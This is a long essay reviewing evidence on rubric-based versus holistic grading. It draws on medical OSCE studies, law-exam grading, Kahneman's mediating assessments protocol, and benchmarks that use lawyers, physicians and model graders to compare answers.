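A model that uses a rubric to compare two whole pieces of work is already combining criteria with overall judgment. Supporters of deliberately combining them argue that a list of criteria helps graders catch omissions and give reasons, while an overall judgment can account for the order of a work's parts, how they interact, and merits the list didn't anticipate.

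In Grove and Meehl's example, a dean cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. Any workable combination of criteria and overall judgment therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for which one to follow when they disagree. The four designs below use different rules.

### Rules other than addition

The smallest change is to keep the criteria but stop simply adding up their points. A *gate* is a criterion that limits the whole score. Suppose the rubric for the man with angina has 40 positive points and deducts 15 if an answer recommends both nitroglycerin and sildenafil. An answer that recommends both drugs but earns every positive point scores 25 points after the deduction. Another answer recommends nitroglycerin, warns him not to take sildenafil and includes little else, so it scores only 20. A gate would cap the score of any answer that recommends both drugs at 0.20.

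| Answer | Points | Score by addition | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, but recommends both drugs | 40 − 15 = 25 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Brief and safe | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The dangerous answer ranks first when points are added up, because it earns back the lost points elsewhere. The gate prevents this and puts it last. A penalty of 40 points would also put it last, so a gate works much like a penalty as large as the rest of the rubric.

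The drawback of the penalty and the gate is that a grader's mistakes can greatly lower a score. If the grader wrongly thinks that a perfect answer recommends both drugs, the answer's score drops to 0.625 under the penalty and to 0.20 under the gate. Extra gates add to the risk. If 5% of sound answers wrongly trigger each of four gates, and the errors are independent, about 19% of sound answers would be capped (1 − 0.95⁴).

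Gates, which fail a script for a single error, also require someone to decide which errors count. Nagl reports that law examiners disagree about this, and he wants them to define the errors before they start grading. He cites a Polish study in which a model grader gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to judgments that the examiners had failed for such errors, though nobody tested whether a gate would have caught them.

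A second rule makes a criterion apply only if some condition holds. In one of Nagl's examples, the answer to a question worth four points determines whether a second question, worth six, arises. Suppose the first is whether there was a contract and the second is whether the client breached it. A candidate who defensibly argues that there was no contract has no breach to discuss. If the grader divides by ten, this sound answer gets at most 40%, but if the grader divides by four, a much shorter piece of work can get full marks. Nagl's solution is for the examiner to write a separate, equally demanding path through the rubric. The grader must also record why a step is missing, because a candidate who wrongly denies the contract skips the breach too. The examiner then has to decide how many points to deduct for that first error.

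Zheng and colleagues combine their ClinConsensus threshold with graded credit above it. An answer that meets *s* of the 30 criteria scores

**max(0, *s* − 9) ÷ 21**

Meeting ten criteria gives a score of 4.8%, meeting fifteen gives 28.6% and meeting thirty gives 100%. The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met 60% of the generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 39% of the case-specific ones.

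The threshold lowered scores but left the 11 models in the same order as plain averages did. GPT-5.2, for example, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9%. Models also hardly ever reached the threshold of ten criteria on generic points alone. The physicians' answers met a median of nine criteria, so at least half of them would score zero.

Some of the zeros may also come from the grader. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold using physicians' marks but score the models with GPT-5.1, which is stricter. On a shared set of model answers, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%.

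### A small mark for the whole answer

None of these rules helps with a quality that no criterion mentions. Some German law examiners deal with this by reserving some points to award on overall impression. Nagl objects that a second grader has nothing to check such points against. He suggests limiting them to a tenth of the total and requiring the grader to give a written reason for awarding them. They could reward, for instance, good weighting of the issues or a sound solution that the examiner did not foresee.

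Suppose the criteria for the aching jaw case are worth 90 points and the overall mark is worth 10. The original reply and the version that opens with the heart warning both earn 90 on the criteria. A doctor could then give the version that opens with the warning 10 more points and the original none, for totals of 100 and 90. The better reply would rank first, but the original would still get 90% of the points.

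Giving the overall judgment a tenth of the marks is enough to separate answers that are close on the criteria, but too little to fail an answer. An answer that trails another by more than ten points on the criteria cannot overtake it, however highly the expert rates it. A larger share would give the expert more influence but leave candidates less protected from a whim. Nagl presents the idea as still needing testing, so there is no evidence yet that a tenth works better than a fifth.

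### Criteria first, verdict last

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two business professors give overall judgment much more power, but only at the end. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019), they describe what they call the mediating assessments protocol, for choices such as whether to buy a company. It has three steps:

1. The decision makers name a handful of key attributes in advance.
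2. They score each attribute separately, using only the evidence on that attribute.
3. They discuss the decision as a whole once all the scores are on the table.

The protocol assesses make-or-break attributes first, so a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud at the company for sale, ends the process early. Kahneman told an interviewer that one purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition", the NZ Herald reported. People form an impression quickly, revise it slowly and let it influence how they interpret later facts. A board that already likes a deal, for example, will tend to exaggerate its benefits.

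Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because they can't account for interactions among the criteria. A doctor using this method on the reply about the aching jaw would mark each item as met, then still judge the reply poor because the warning comes last. The drawbacks are that an expert has to read every answer and that nothing limits her final verdict.

An interview system that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956 inspired the protocol. Interviewers' overall impressions had predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had interviewers score six attributes separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the simple average of the scores predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the scores gave the best predictions.

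Later research on hiring supports the first half of this finding. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) pooled 245 results covering 86,311 people. They estimated that structured interviews correlated .44 with later job performance and unstructured ones .33, according to Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012). Huffcutt and Murphy note in *Structured interviews* that a more recent meta-analysis found structured interviews had the highest average validity of the selection methods it compared.

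But these comparisons show only that structure helps, which defenders of rubrics already believe, and not that a final verdict adds anything to the scores. The article relies on the army result for that, but the army combined the intuitive rating with the scores, whereas the protocol lets the final discussion overrule them. This puts its users closer to the counsellors in Meehl's book, who saw a formula's prediction and tended to do worse than the formula. The army result therefore fits a bounded overall mark better than the protocol. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that adopted the method and was pleased with it, but they say that measurable effects will take years to assess.

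### Criteria drawn from experts' preferences

Experts can also give their overall judgment before anyone writes the criteria. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians voted on which answer was better. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the original users' preferences less often, 60% to 64% of the time.

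GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician corrected the draft and added missing items, and a second audited the result. If they disagreed, the draft went through another round. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

Lyu and colleagues used the criteria as rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. They compared the physician-revised criteria with GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts on HealthBench and a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med.

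| Test | Before training | Draft criteria | Physician-revised criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

Most of the gain on the hard questions and on safety came from the drafts, and the revised criteria did slightly worse on safety. The physicians' work made more difference to the overall HealthBench score and to reasoning.

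The project was also very quick, taking 632 physician-hours, or about five and a half minutes per case. By comparison, Zheng and colleagues report that writing a single ClinConsensus case took 8 to 16 hours. If the 632 hours cover all three votes, the revision and the audit, each step took about a minute. A physician may be able to spot a wrong dose in a list in that time, but has little time to think about what the list leaves out.

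The physicians also didn't give GPT-5.1 the reasons for their votes, so each draft was the model's guess at why they had preferred one answer. The instructions asked for criteria in "positive, additive form", which excludes gates. Once the criteria exist, a model applies them to new answers with no expert involved, so the grading can still miss a merit or fault that neither of the two original answers showed.

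Lyu and colleagues then condensed the revised criteria into 119 general principles. One is that advice on a possible emergency should be calm and set out the next steps in order. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into new criteria for each of the same questions, and training on those worked about as well (51.1 on HealthBench and 24.4 on its hard questions). Perhaps most of what the physicians added was general advice that applies across cases. Or perhaps the benchmarks don't reward the case-specific part.

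These results depend on benchmarks, and HealthBench is a set of rubrics, so a model trained on criteria may score well on it without giving advice that doctors prefer. A more direct test would check whether the finished criteria rank new pairs of answers as physicians do. ClinAlign is at least closer to what patients ask than *Rubrics as Rewards*, an earlier method that relied mainly on exam-style medical questions.

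### Bias and anchoring

Defenders of rubrics object that an overall mark reintroduces the bias that the criteria were meant to prevent. Nagl cites studies in which law grades rose with the length of the script, legible handwriting and legal jargon. A limit of a tenth reduces the effect of this bias, and a written reason exposes some of it, although a grader who likes long answers can justify a higher mark by calling them "thorough". The protocol guards against this bias only through the delay.

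Defenders of holistic grading have the opposite worry, that marking the criteria first sways the overall judgment. A doctor who has just ticked every item for the aching jaw may find it hard to call the reply poor. In *The risks of thoroughness*, a study of a clinical exam where students move between stations, examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and gave 57 others only a single overall rating per station, because filling in a checklist first could have influenced the rating. Many real exams don't separate the two, so their overall ratings aren't independent of the checklists. The Swiss medical licensing exam of 2014 put 25 to 38 checklist items and two overall ratings on the same form, according to *Usability and preference of electronic vs. paper and pencil OSCE checklists*.

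The overall grade can also influence the criterion scores, as it did when Sadler's academics adjusted those scores to fit it. An exam board could prevent this by locking the criterion scores before it asks for the overall grade.

What to do is less obvious when a model marks the criteria. Nagl advises examiners to form their own view before they see a model's grade, because second readers drift towards a grade they have seen. Kahneman and colleagues, however, advise waiting for the scores before forming an overall view. An examiner can do both if she marks the criteria herself, gives her verdict and only then looks at the model's marks, but then the model saves her no time.

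## What medical examinations found about checklists and overall ratings

Medical schools have compared the two methods on human candidates for decades. Most of their evidence comes from the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in the 1970s. Candidates move through timed stations with one task at each, such as finding out why a patient is short of breath or stitching a wound. If the task involves a patient, a trained *simulated patient* usually plays the part, so that every candidate hears the same story. An examiner watches and fills in a checklist, gives an overall rating, or does both.

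*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) describes an exam at a Saudi college in which students had six minutes at each of ten stations. Examiners ticked off a checklist while they watched and then gave an overall mark from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

Medical schools adopted the OSCE because the traditional clinical examination, in which a candidate typically saw only one or two real patients, had serious reliability and validity problems. Newble warns in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* that an OSCE also has to be long to be reliable.

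Medical researchers also use the name "global rating" for a short set of broad scales, such as one for organization and one for communication. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies, in which the global ratings had six items on average and the checklists had 19. Many of the studies therefore compared a few broad judgments with many narrow ones. A result in favour of the broad scales also supports the kind of rubric that Chen and colleagues call analytic.

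### Agreement between examiners

The checklist was supposed to make the examination objective. In *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguished objectivity, the goal of a mark free of the examiner's personal influence, from objectification, a set of techniques for reducing measurement error, such as splitting a performance into small items. They reviewed studies that compared objectified methods with subjective ones and concluded that the objectified methods were not inherently more reliable. Such methods could also trivialize what the examination measured and harm how students studied.

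In *How not to put the O into an OSCE*, Wilkinson (2018) describes a new OSCE he ran at his own medical school, with 20 five-minute stations and two examiners at each. The correlation between the two examiners' marks ranged from .37 to .90. He tried to raise it by adding more checklists, but agreement did not improve and may have got worse, and the examiners complained that they hardly had time to look at the student. Agreement improved after the school turned the checklists into bullet points of things to look for and left the examiners free to give overall ratings. This is one school's experience without a comparison group, and the examiners may also have got better with practice.

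Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue in *Assessing professional competence* that an examination's reliability depends on how widely it samples a candidate's work, not on how structured it is. Doctors who handle one case well often handle the next one badly. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, cite earlier research in which the correlation between performances on different cases rarely exceeded .1 to .3. So even if two examiners agree perfectly about how a candidate treated a stroke, they still know little about how she would treat a burn.

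The 1996 study in the last section that gave students either checklist marks or overall ratings, but not both, fits this view. Despite the checklists' extra detail, the two methods were equally reliable across examiners and across the eight stations, and their scores correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

### Experience and the thoroughness effect

An examination should also give better doctors higher marks, and researchers usually test this by checking whether scores rise with training. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 trainee surgeons, in their first to sixth years of training, at eight 15-minute stations with models of operations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while a second surgeon gave only an overall rating.

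The checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. The overall ratings were about as reliable and valid with a checklist as without one. This makes it less likely that marking the criteria first distorts the overall rating, at least when surgeons grade operations they know well. It also suggests that marking them first does little to improve the rating.

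Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared medical students on hospital placements, trainee family doctors and experienced family physicians. According to Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, the experienced physicians scored significantly lower than both other groups on the checklists but significantly higher on the broad ratings.

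The usual explanation is that a checklist rewards thoroughness, while experts are selective. Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath, and a checklist gives one point for each of 20 questions. A student asks 15 of them, including ones about her childhood illnesses and pets. A doctor hears that she has just got off a long flight, suspects a blood clot in the lung, and asks only eight of the questions, including whether one calf is swollen. The doctor uses each answer to choose the next question and may well reach the diagnosis first, but scores 40% to the student's 75%.

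There is less evidence for this explanation than for the difference in scores. For *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 students, 14 trainees and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews each, and classified everything each person said to the patient. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the physicians'. The rest of the physicians' remarks included summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy, which a list of questions does not credit. But only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to count and classify. With 14 people in each group, they could also have missed real differences.

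The 1999 result also counts against checklists only if the physicians actually handled the patients better. Their experience makes this likely. The examiners' overall ratings also suggest it, but an examiner may recognize an experienced doctor by her manner and rate her higher for it.

Candidates also change their behaviour to suit the marking. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist scored higher on the checklist and lower on the broad ratings than students who expected broad ratings. Those expecting a checklist asked many closed questions to gather facts, while the others asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. A checklist can therefore make an examination worse even if it ranks the candidates correctly, because it encourages them to interview patients in a way that examiners like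 less.

### Results in favour of checklists

Wood and Pugh, two medical education researchers in Ottawa, point out that the belief that checklists miss expertise came mainly from the 1999 study, which used only two psychiatry stations. They looked at 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine trainees in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores. This is strong evidence against that belief as a general rule, although the most senior candidates were still trainees. Doctors may learn to skip steps only after years of practice, and the 1999 study included doctors with that experience.

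*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) tested 15 interns, 15 cardiology trainees and 15 consultants, who all made ultrasound recordings of the same healthy man's heart. One expert graded all the recordings without knowing who had made them. The checklist total correlated .74 with the doctors' level of expertise, and a single overall mark correlated .76. The consultants scored higher on the checklist than the interns, even though they took a median of 17 minutes against the interns' 35. Danish guidelines specified which images to record, so experts had few shortcuts to take.

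Even so, one consultant scored 109 out of 440 on the checklist, about the same as the median intern (110), although no consultant got an overall mark below "adequate". The checklist gave no points for missing images, so this consultant may have lost points by leaving some out.

Reliability varies a good deal between studies. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) had 12 examiners, six of whom had marked OSCEs before, grade films of 12 students at four stations. The tasks included putting a halter on a cow and bandaging a horse. The table compares their results with those of other studies. In every row, 1 would mean perfect consistency or agreement.

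| Study | What the figure measures | Checklist | Overall or broad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr, 1998 | Consistency across stations | .79 | .85 alone, .89 after a checklist |
| Read and colleagues, experienced examiners | Consistency across stations and examiners | .76 | .86 |
| Read and colleagues, new examiners | Consistency across stations and examiners | .42 | .70 |
| Dankbaar and colleagues | Agreement between examiners | .30 (correct), .39 (on time) | .50 |
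| Nielsen and colleagues | Agreement between two examiners | .95 | .61 |
| Ilgen and colleagues, pooled | Agreement between examiners | .81 | .78 |
| Ilgen and colleagues, pooled | Consistency across stations | .69 | .80 |

The ultrasound study found the largest advantage for a checklist, but that advantage depends on how the points are combined. When Nielsen and colleagues used the average item score instead of the total, agreement between graders fell from .95 to .66. The total also reflects how many images the doctor recorded, which two graders can easily agree on. The items were five-point ratings of image quality rather than simple yes-or-no checks.

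Ilgen and colleagues pooled results from studies with 1,819 trainees in all, and their analysis is the best summary of the evidence. Examiners using checklists agreed with each other more than critics had claimed. Checklists and overall ratings usually separated levels of training about equally well, and where one did better, it was usually the overall rating. Overall ratings were also more consistent across stations, but this is harder to interpret because most examinations used the same rating scale at every station and a new checklist for each, so examiners had more practice with the scale. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, raises the related concern that a general scale may define expertise too narrowly.

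### When the two scores disagree

Across 16 of the studies in the review, checklist scores and ratings correlated at .76 on average, so checklist scores explained about 58% of the variation in ratings. But in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both forms, which probably raised the correlation.

Dankbaar and colleagues studied 144 Dutch trainee doctors at the end of a two-week emergency course. Each trainee treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes while an examiner marked whether they made a short list of critical decisions correctly and on time. The examiner also scored nine broader skills and gave an overall mark out of ten for the ability to care for acutely ill patients independently. The checklist score correlated only .19 with the overall mark, while the scores for the nine broader skills correlated .85 with it. The overall mark correlated modestly with a written knowledge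 test (.27), but the checklist score did not correlate significantly with that test.

The examiners came from different specialties and disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that broader ratings should replace checklists in general, but part of the low correlation between checklist scores and overall marks comes from the cases they used. On three of the four cases, trainees met 92% to 96% of the items on average, so their scores differed little. On the fourth, a trauma patient with severe bleeding, the average was only 40%, yet the average overall mark was about the same as on the others. The examiners seem to have allowed for the difficulty of the case, which isn't possible with a fixed checklist. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the correlation among trainees who treated the same case nearer .4, which is still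 low but less extreme.

In Khan and Khan's Saudi study of 93 students at 20 stations, the relationship between checklist scores and overall marks varied widely by station. The share of variation that the two scores had in common (R²) ranged from .35 to .87. The lowest value came from a physical examination station where students scored 98% on average, so there was again little variation to explain. The highest came from a station on managing a patient's treatment. Stations on taking a patient's history ranged from .40 to .85, and Khan and Khan think differences between examiners and simulated patients may be the reason. Mahmoud found a correlation of .86 among 71 students in Riyadh, though there too each examiner filled in both forms.

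Khan and Khan recommend letting the checklist decide who passes when it agrees poorly with overall ratings, and using overall ratings to help with borderline students. Their data do not test this rule, because the study had no separate measure of skill to show which score was right when the two disagreed.

### Repairing the checklist

If long checklists reward thoroughness, examiners could keep only the items that help distinguish between possible diagnoses. For the breathless woman, these might be six questions that help tell a clot from pneumonia, asthma or heart failure. If the doctor asked all six and the student asked three, the doctor would outscore the student, 100% to 50%.

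In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) note that earlier research on physical examination had found short checklists, limited to items that separate competing diagnoses, more consistent than long ones. They extended the comparison to six simulated patient cases written by teachers at four Chicago-area medical schools. Each case had a checklist of about 20 items, and four clinicians picked out the discriminating ones. This approach keeps the yes-or-no format but relies on expert judgment to choose the items, so a doctor who reaches the correct diagnosis in a way the clinicians did not foresee could still lose points.

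An item can also discriminate statistically, meaning that strong candidates meet it more often than weak ones. *Using Item Analysis to Assess Objectively the Quality of the Calgary-Cambridge OSCE* tested this for a 33-item communication checklist with 150 first-year students. It rated the discrimination of 22 items as moderate or excellent, while the other 11 did little to separate the students. But removing all such items would be a mistake. If every candidate calls for help in an emergency, that item doesn't separate them, but an examiner would still need to know if someone didn't call.

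Another way to improve checklists is to group small items into larger ones. Mahmoud cites work by Pell and colleagues in which an OSCE became more reliable when a rating scale replaced related items, for example one scale for all of drug treatment. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* describes a wider move from yes-or-no lists towards such grouped items and "key features". These newer checklists are closer to the broad ratings that critics of checklists prefer, so older results may not apply to them.

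Many problems with checklists may also come from careless writing. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review of 29 papers on OSCEs, of which only 41% described how the checklists were developed and three reported using published evidence. A poor result for one checklist is therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully written one could perform.

### What carries over to written advice

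Some drawbacks of checklists come from grading a live performance. Wilkinson's examiners missed things because they were looking at their forms, but someone grading a letter can reread it, and a model grader can check each criterion separately. A single written reply also has room for only one or two questions, however valuable, so the danger of asking too few largely disappears.

The thoroughness effect probably carries over to written answers in a different form. A candidate at a station loses time with each needless question, while the writer of an answer can easily add another sentence and leave the reader to find the important one. An expert's answer that leaves out what the patient doesn't need can therefore score lower than a longer one. This may partly explain the physicians' low scores on ClinConsensus, though they may also have forgotten things that mattered.

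The skills closest to giving advice have the least evidence. Sherbino's *A Checklist Manifesto* points out that nearly all the studies Ilgen and colleagues reviewed tested technical skills such as surgery, and that the review excluded studies with simulated patients. The high average agreement on checklists for technical tasks therefore does not show that graders would agree about whether an explanation suits a frightened patient. In Dankbaar and colleagues' study, agreement on communication was only .27, even though the examiners used broad ratings.

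The lesson about sampling does apply, since a benchmark with thousands of questions can give a stable average under either method. But if the rubric rewards needless detail in every case, adding cases will not correct that bias. Developers could look for it by borrowing a test from medical schools. They would ask students, trainees and experienced doctors to answer the same questions in writing, then check whether the rubric ranks the experienced doctors' answers highest. If the rubric ranked the students higher, but other experts preferred the experienced doctors' answers without knowing who wrote them, the rubric would probably be rewarding thoroughness. A rubric that passed could still fail to separate two good answers, because distinguishing a doctor from a student is much easier than choosing between two doctors.

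## What lawyers' gradings show: rubric scores against comparisons

The lawyers in JudgmentBench had to make a similarly hard choice, because one capable model wrote all the answers they graded. Yang and colleagues found that comparisons separated the model's stronger answers from its weaker ones much better than rubrics did. Rubrics have done better in studies of law exams, where answers differ far more.

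### An order of quality known beforehand

To test the two methods fairly, Yang and colleagues needed a standard independent of both, so they built differences in quality into the answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

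A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work. They were also fairly subtle, as GPT-5.4 chose the intended answer only 67% to 69% of the time when it compared answers from neighbouring levels. The 51 lawyers then spent about 242 hours on 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | .908 | .150 |
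| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks on which "good" ranks above "intermediate" | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks on which "excellent" ranks above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks on which "excellent" ranks above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

With only 30 tasks, the rubric's 53% to 60% could be the result of tossing a coin.

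Comparisons appear to work almost perfectly and rubrics hardly at all when measured by rank correlation, but comparisons lead by only 13 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 19) when judgments are scored one at a time. The results differ because the rank correlation is computed from the lawyers' pooled judgments. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer two times in three, the majority will be right 92% of the time, but if each is right 54% of the time, the majority will be right only 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, but these methods have much the same effect.

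The rank correlation also exaggerates differences because each task has only three levels to rank. Without ties, a task's correlation can only be 1, .5, −.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a perfect correlation to .5.

Pooling helps only if the lawyers favor the correct order on average. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, adding graders gives a more precise estimate of the wrong order. The pooled figure matters most to a developer who ranks models using many graders. For a partner choosing between two drafts on her own, the 66.9% is more relevant, and it means that about one choice in three went against the intended order.

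The time saved by comparing also depends on the number of answers. Three answers need three scores or three comparisons, but ten answers need ten scores or 45 comparisons to cover every pair. At the median speeds, scoring all ten would take 47 minutes and comparing every pair would take 86 minutes. Graders can compare only a sample of the pairs, though, and the scoring time doesn't include writing the rubric.

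### Criteria that rarely told the answers apart

Yang and colleagues checked how often each criterion favoured the better answer. For each task, they paired every scored answer at one level with every scored answer at another, and compared their points on each positive criterion. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. When "excellent" answers were compared with "intermediate" ones, the excellent answer got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

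A criterion unrelated to the intended quality can easily produce this many ties. If 85% of answers meet it at every level of quality, two answers will tie on it about 75% of the time (.85² + .15²). Total scores still varied widely, so the problem wasn't that nearly every answer got full marks. Some of the variation came from the graders, who agreed only moderately when scoring the same answer.

Changing the formula only slightly improved the lawyers' scores. When Yang and colleagues removed all the penalties, "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" on 63% of tasks instead of 57%. They tried only one other way of adding up the points, so this is a limited test of whether a list of criteria is missing something. The result still suggests that the lawyers' poor results came mainly from the criteria or how the lawyers applied them.

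Penalties mattered much more when GPT-5.4 did the grading. It gave "excellent" answers an average of 10.3 positive points and deducted 3.0, while it gave "intermediate" answers 9.4 and deducted 1.9. Without the deductions, it scored "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The better answers were longer, so they may have contained more to penalize.

The results also varied by type of work. The lawyers' rubric scores had a rank correlation with the intended order of .429 on the 14 litigation tasks, but −.094 on the 16 transactional tasks, such as advising on a merger. A single average therefore hides that some of the rubrics worked better than others.

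### How much of the preference was for length

"Excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones, and in 99.3% of the original comparisons the better answer was also the longer one. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would therefore have been right almost every time and seemed very good at recognizing quality. The lawyers were right less often than that, so they clearly weren't choosing by length alone. They were also no more likely to choose the better answer when the gap in length was larger.

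To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 1,000 words and the "intermediate" one 500, the model wrote a new "intermediate" answer of about 1,500 words, and the "excellent" answer stayed the same. The lawyers had preferred the "excellent" answers 70.3% of the time before the change and preferred them 43.7% of the time after it.

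To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Call the effect of length *L* and the effect of everything else *Q*, both in percentage points:

**50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3**

**50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7**

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives *L* = 13.3, which leaves *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise, and everything else could account for anywhere from 6% to 57%.

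Some of that 66% may not be bias. A longer legal answer may cover an exception that the client needs to know about, so the lawyers may have been right to change their minds when the model had to write 1,500 words instead of 500. The model may equally have padded the answer, and the experiment doesn't show which happened.

The same equations imply that lawyers would choose the "excellent" answer 57% of the time if length gave neither side an advantage. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of judgments, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Even so, comparisons may have a much smaller lead over rubric scores when answers are equally long.

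Answer length also makes the results for model graders hard to interpret. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested matched the intended order more often when comparing answers than when using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% of its comparisons, while the lawyers did so in 66.9% of theirs. But a model that always chose the longer answer would have scored over 99%, so this doesn't show that Claude judges legal work better than lawyers do.

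### Unstated expertise, an easier task or weak rubrics

Yang and colleagues consider three explanations for why comparisons did better than rubric scores. Lawyers may recognize qualities they can't list in advance, such as persuasive force and strategic judgment, as defenders of holistic grading would expect. Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one. Or the rubrics, which Harvey wrote before the study, may not have been suited to measuring these differences in quality.

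The advantage of comparisons over rubric scores was smallest for the most experienced lawyers. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience matched the intended order in 74.3% of comparisons and 55.5% of rubric judgments, while the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched it in 55.7% and 50.6%. If unstated expertise were the main reason for the advantage, it should have been largest for the most experienced lawyers, so this pattern better fits the explanation that comparing is an easier task.

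The senior lawyers may also have had a different idea of quality. A partner who wants a short memo may prefer the "good" version to a longer "excellent" one, and the study would count her choice as a mistake. Seven lawyers are too few to settle this.

There is also evidence for the third explanation. Yang and colleagues found that 80% of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics concerned one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. The rubrics were therefore relevant, but an answer can mention every restriction in a merger agreement and still analyse none of them well. The many ties would make sense if most answers mentioned much the same points but differed in how well they analysed them.

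Nagl objects that the instructions to the model raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they treat, and rubrics capture those differences. Yang and colleagues did test mixed answers, such as ones strong on depth but weak on precision. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric judgments, a gap similar to that for ordinary answers at neighbouring levels. However, no lawyers graded the mixed answers, and the differences still came from instructions to a model.

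### Law exams where rubrics worked well

Law exams, by contrast, suggest that a rubric helps a model match a professor's grades. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce professors' grades on 205 students' final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations at leading American law schools. Nagl reports that the model's grades correlated with the professor's at .78 to .93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at .66 to .80 when it had no detailed guidance. Scoring each part of the rubric separately did not improve the match, and neither did comparing exams in pairs with the rubric at hand.

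A high correlation with a professor's grades doesn't show that those grades are right. When one professor regraded a single question, the two sets of human marks were closer to each other than to the model's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Eric Posner, a co-author of the paper, argues that most exams have a range of reasonable grades. He notes in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to a particular professor's approach but limits judgment when a student gives a creative or unexpected answer. The scripts for which a rubric works worst may therefore be too few to lower the correlation much.

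Correlation also ignores constant errors. A model that gave every script three points too many would have a perfect correlation with the professor, but it would pass students who should fail. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, used a stricter measure for German exams, the quadratic weighted kappa:

**kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two grades ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)**

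A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the gap between two scores, so one disagreement of six points counts as much as nine disagreements of two points. The study tested 27 models on student answers to two cases, with and without a rubric and a sample solution.

| | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Student scripts | 16, from a timed mock exam | 71, from a take-home exam |
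| Average length | 1,481 words | 6,573 words |
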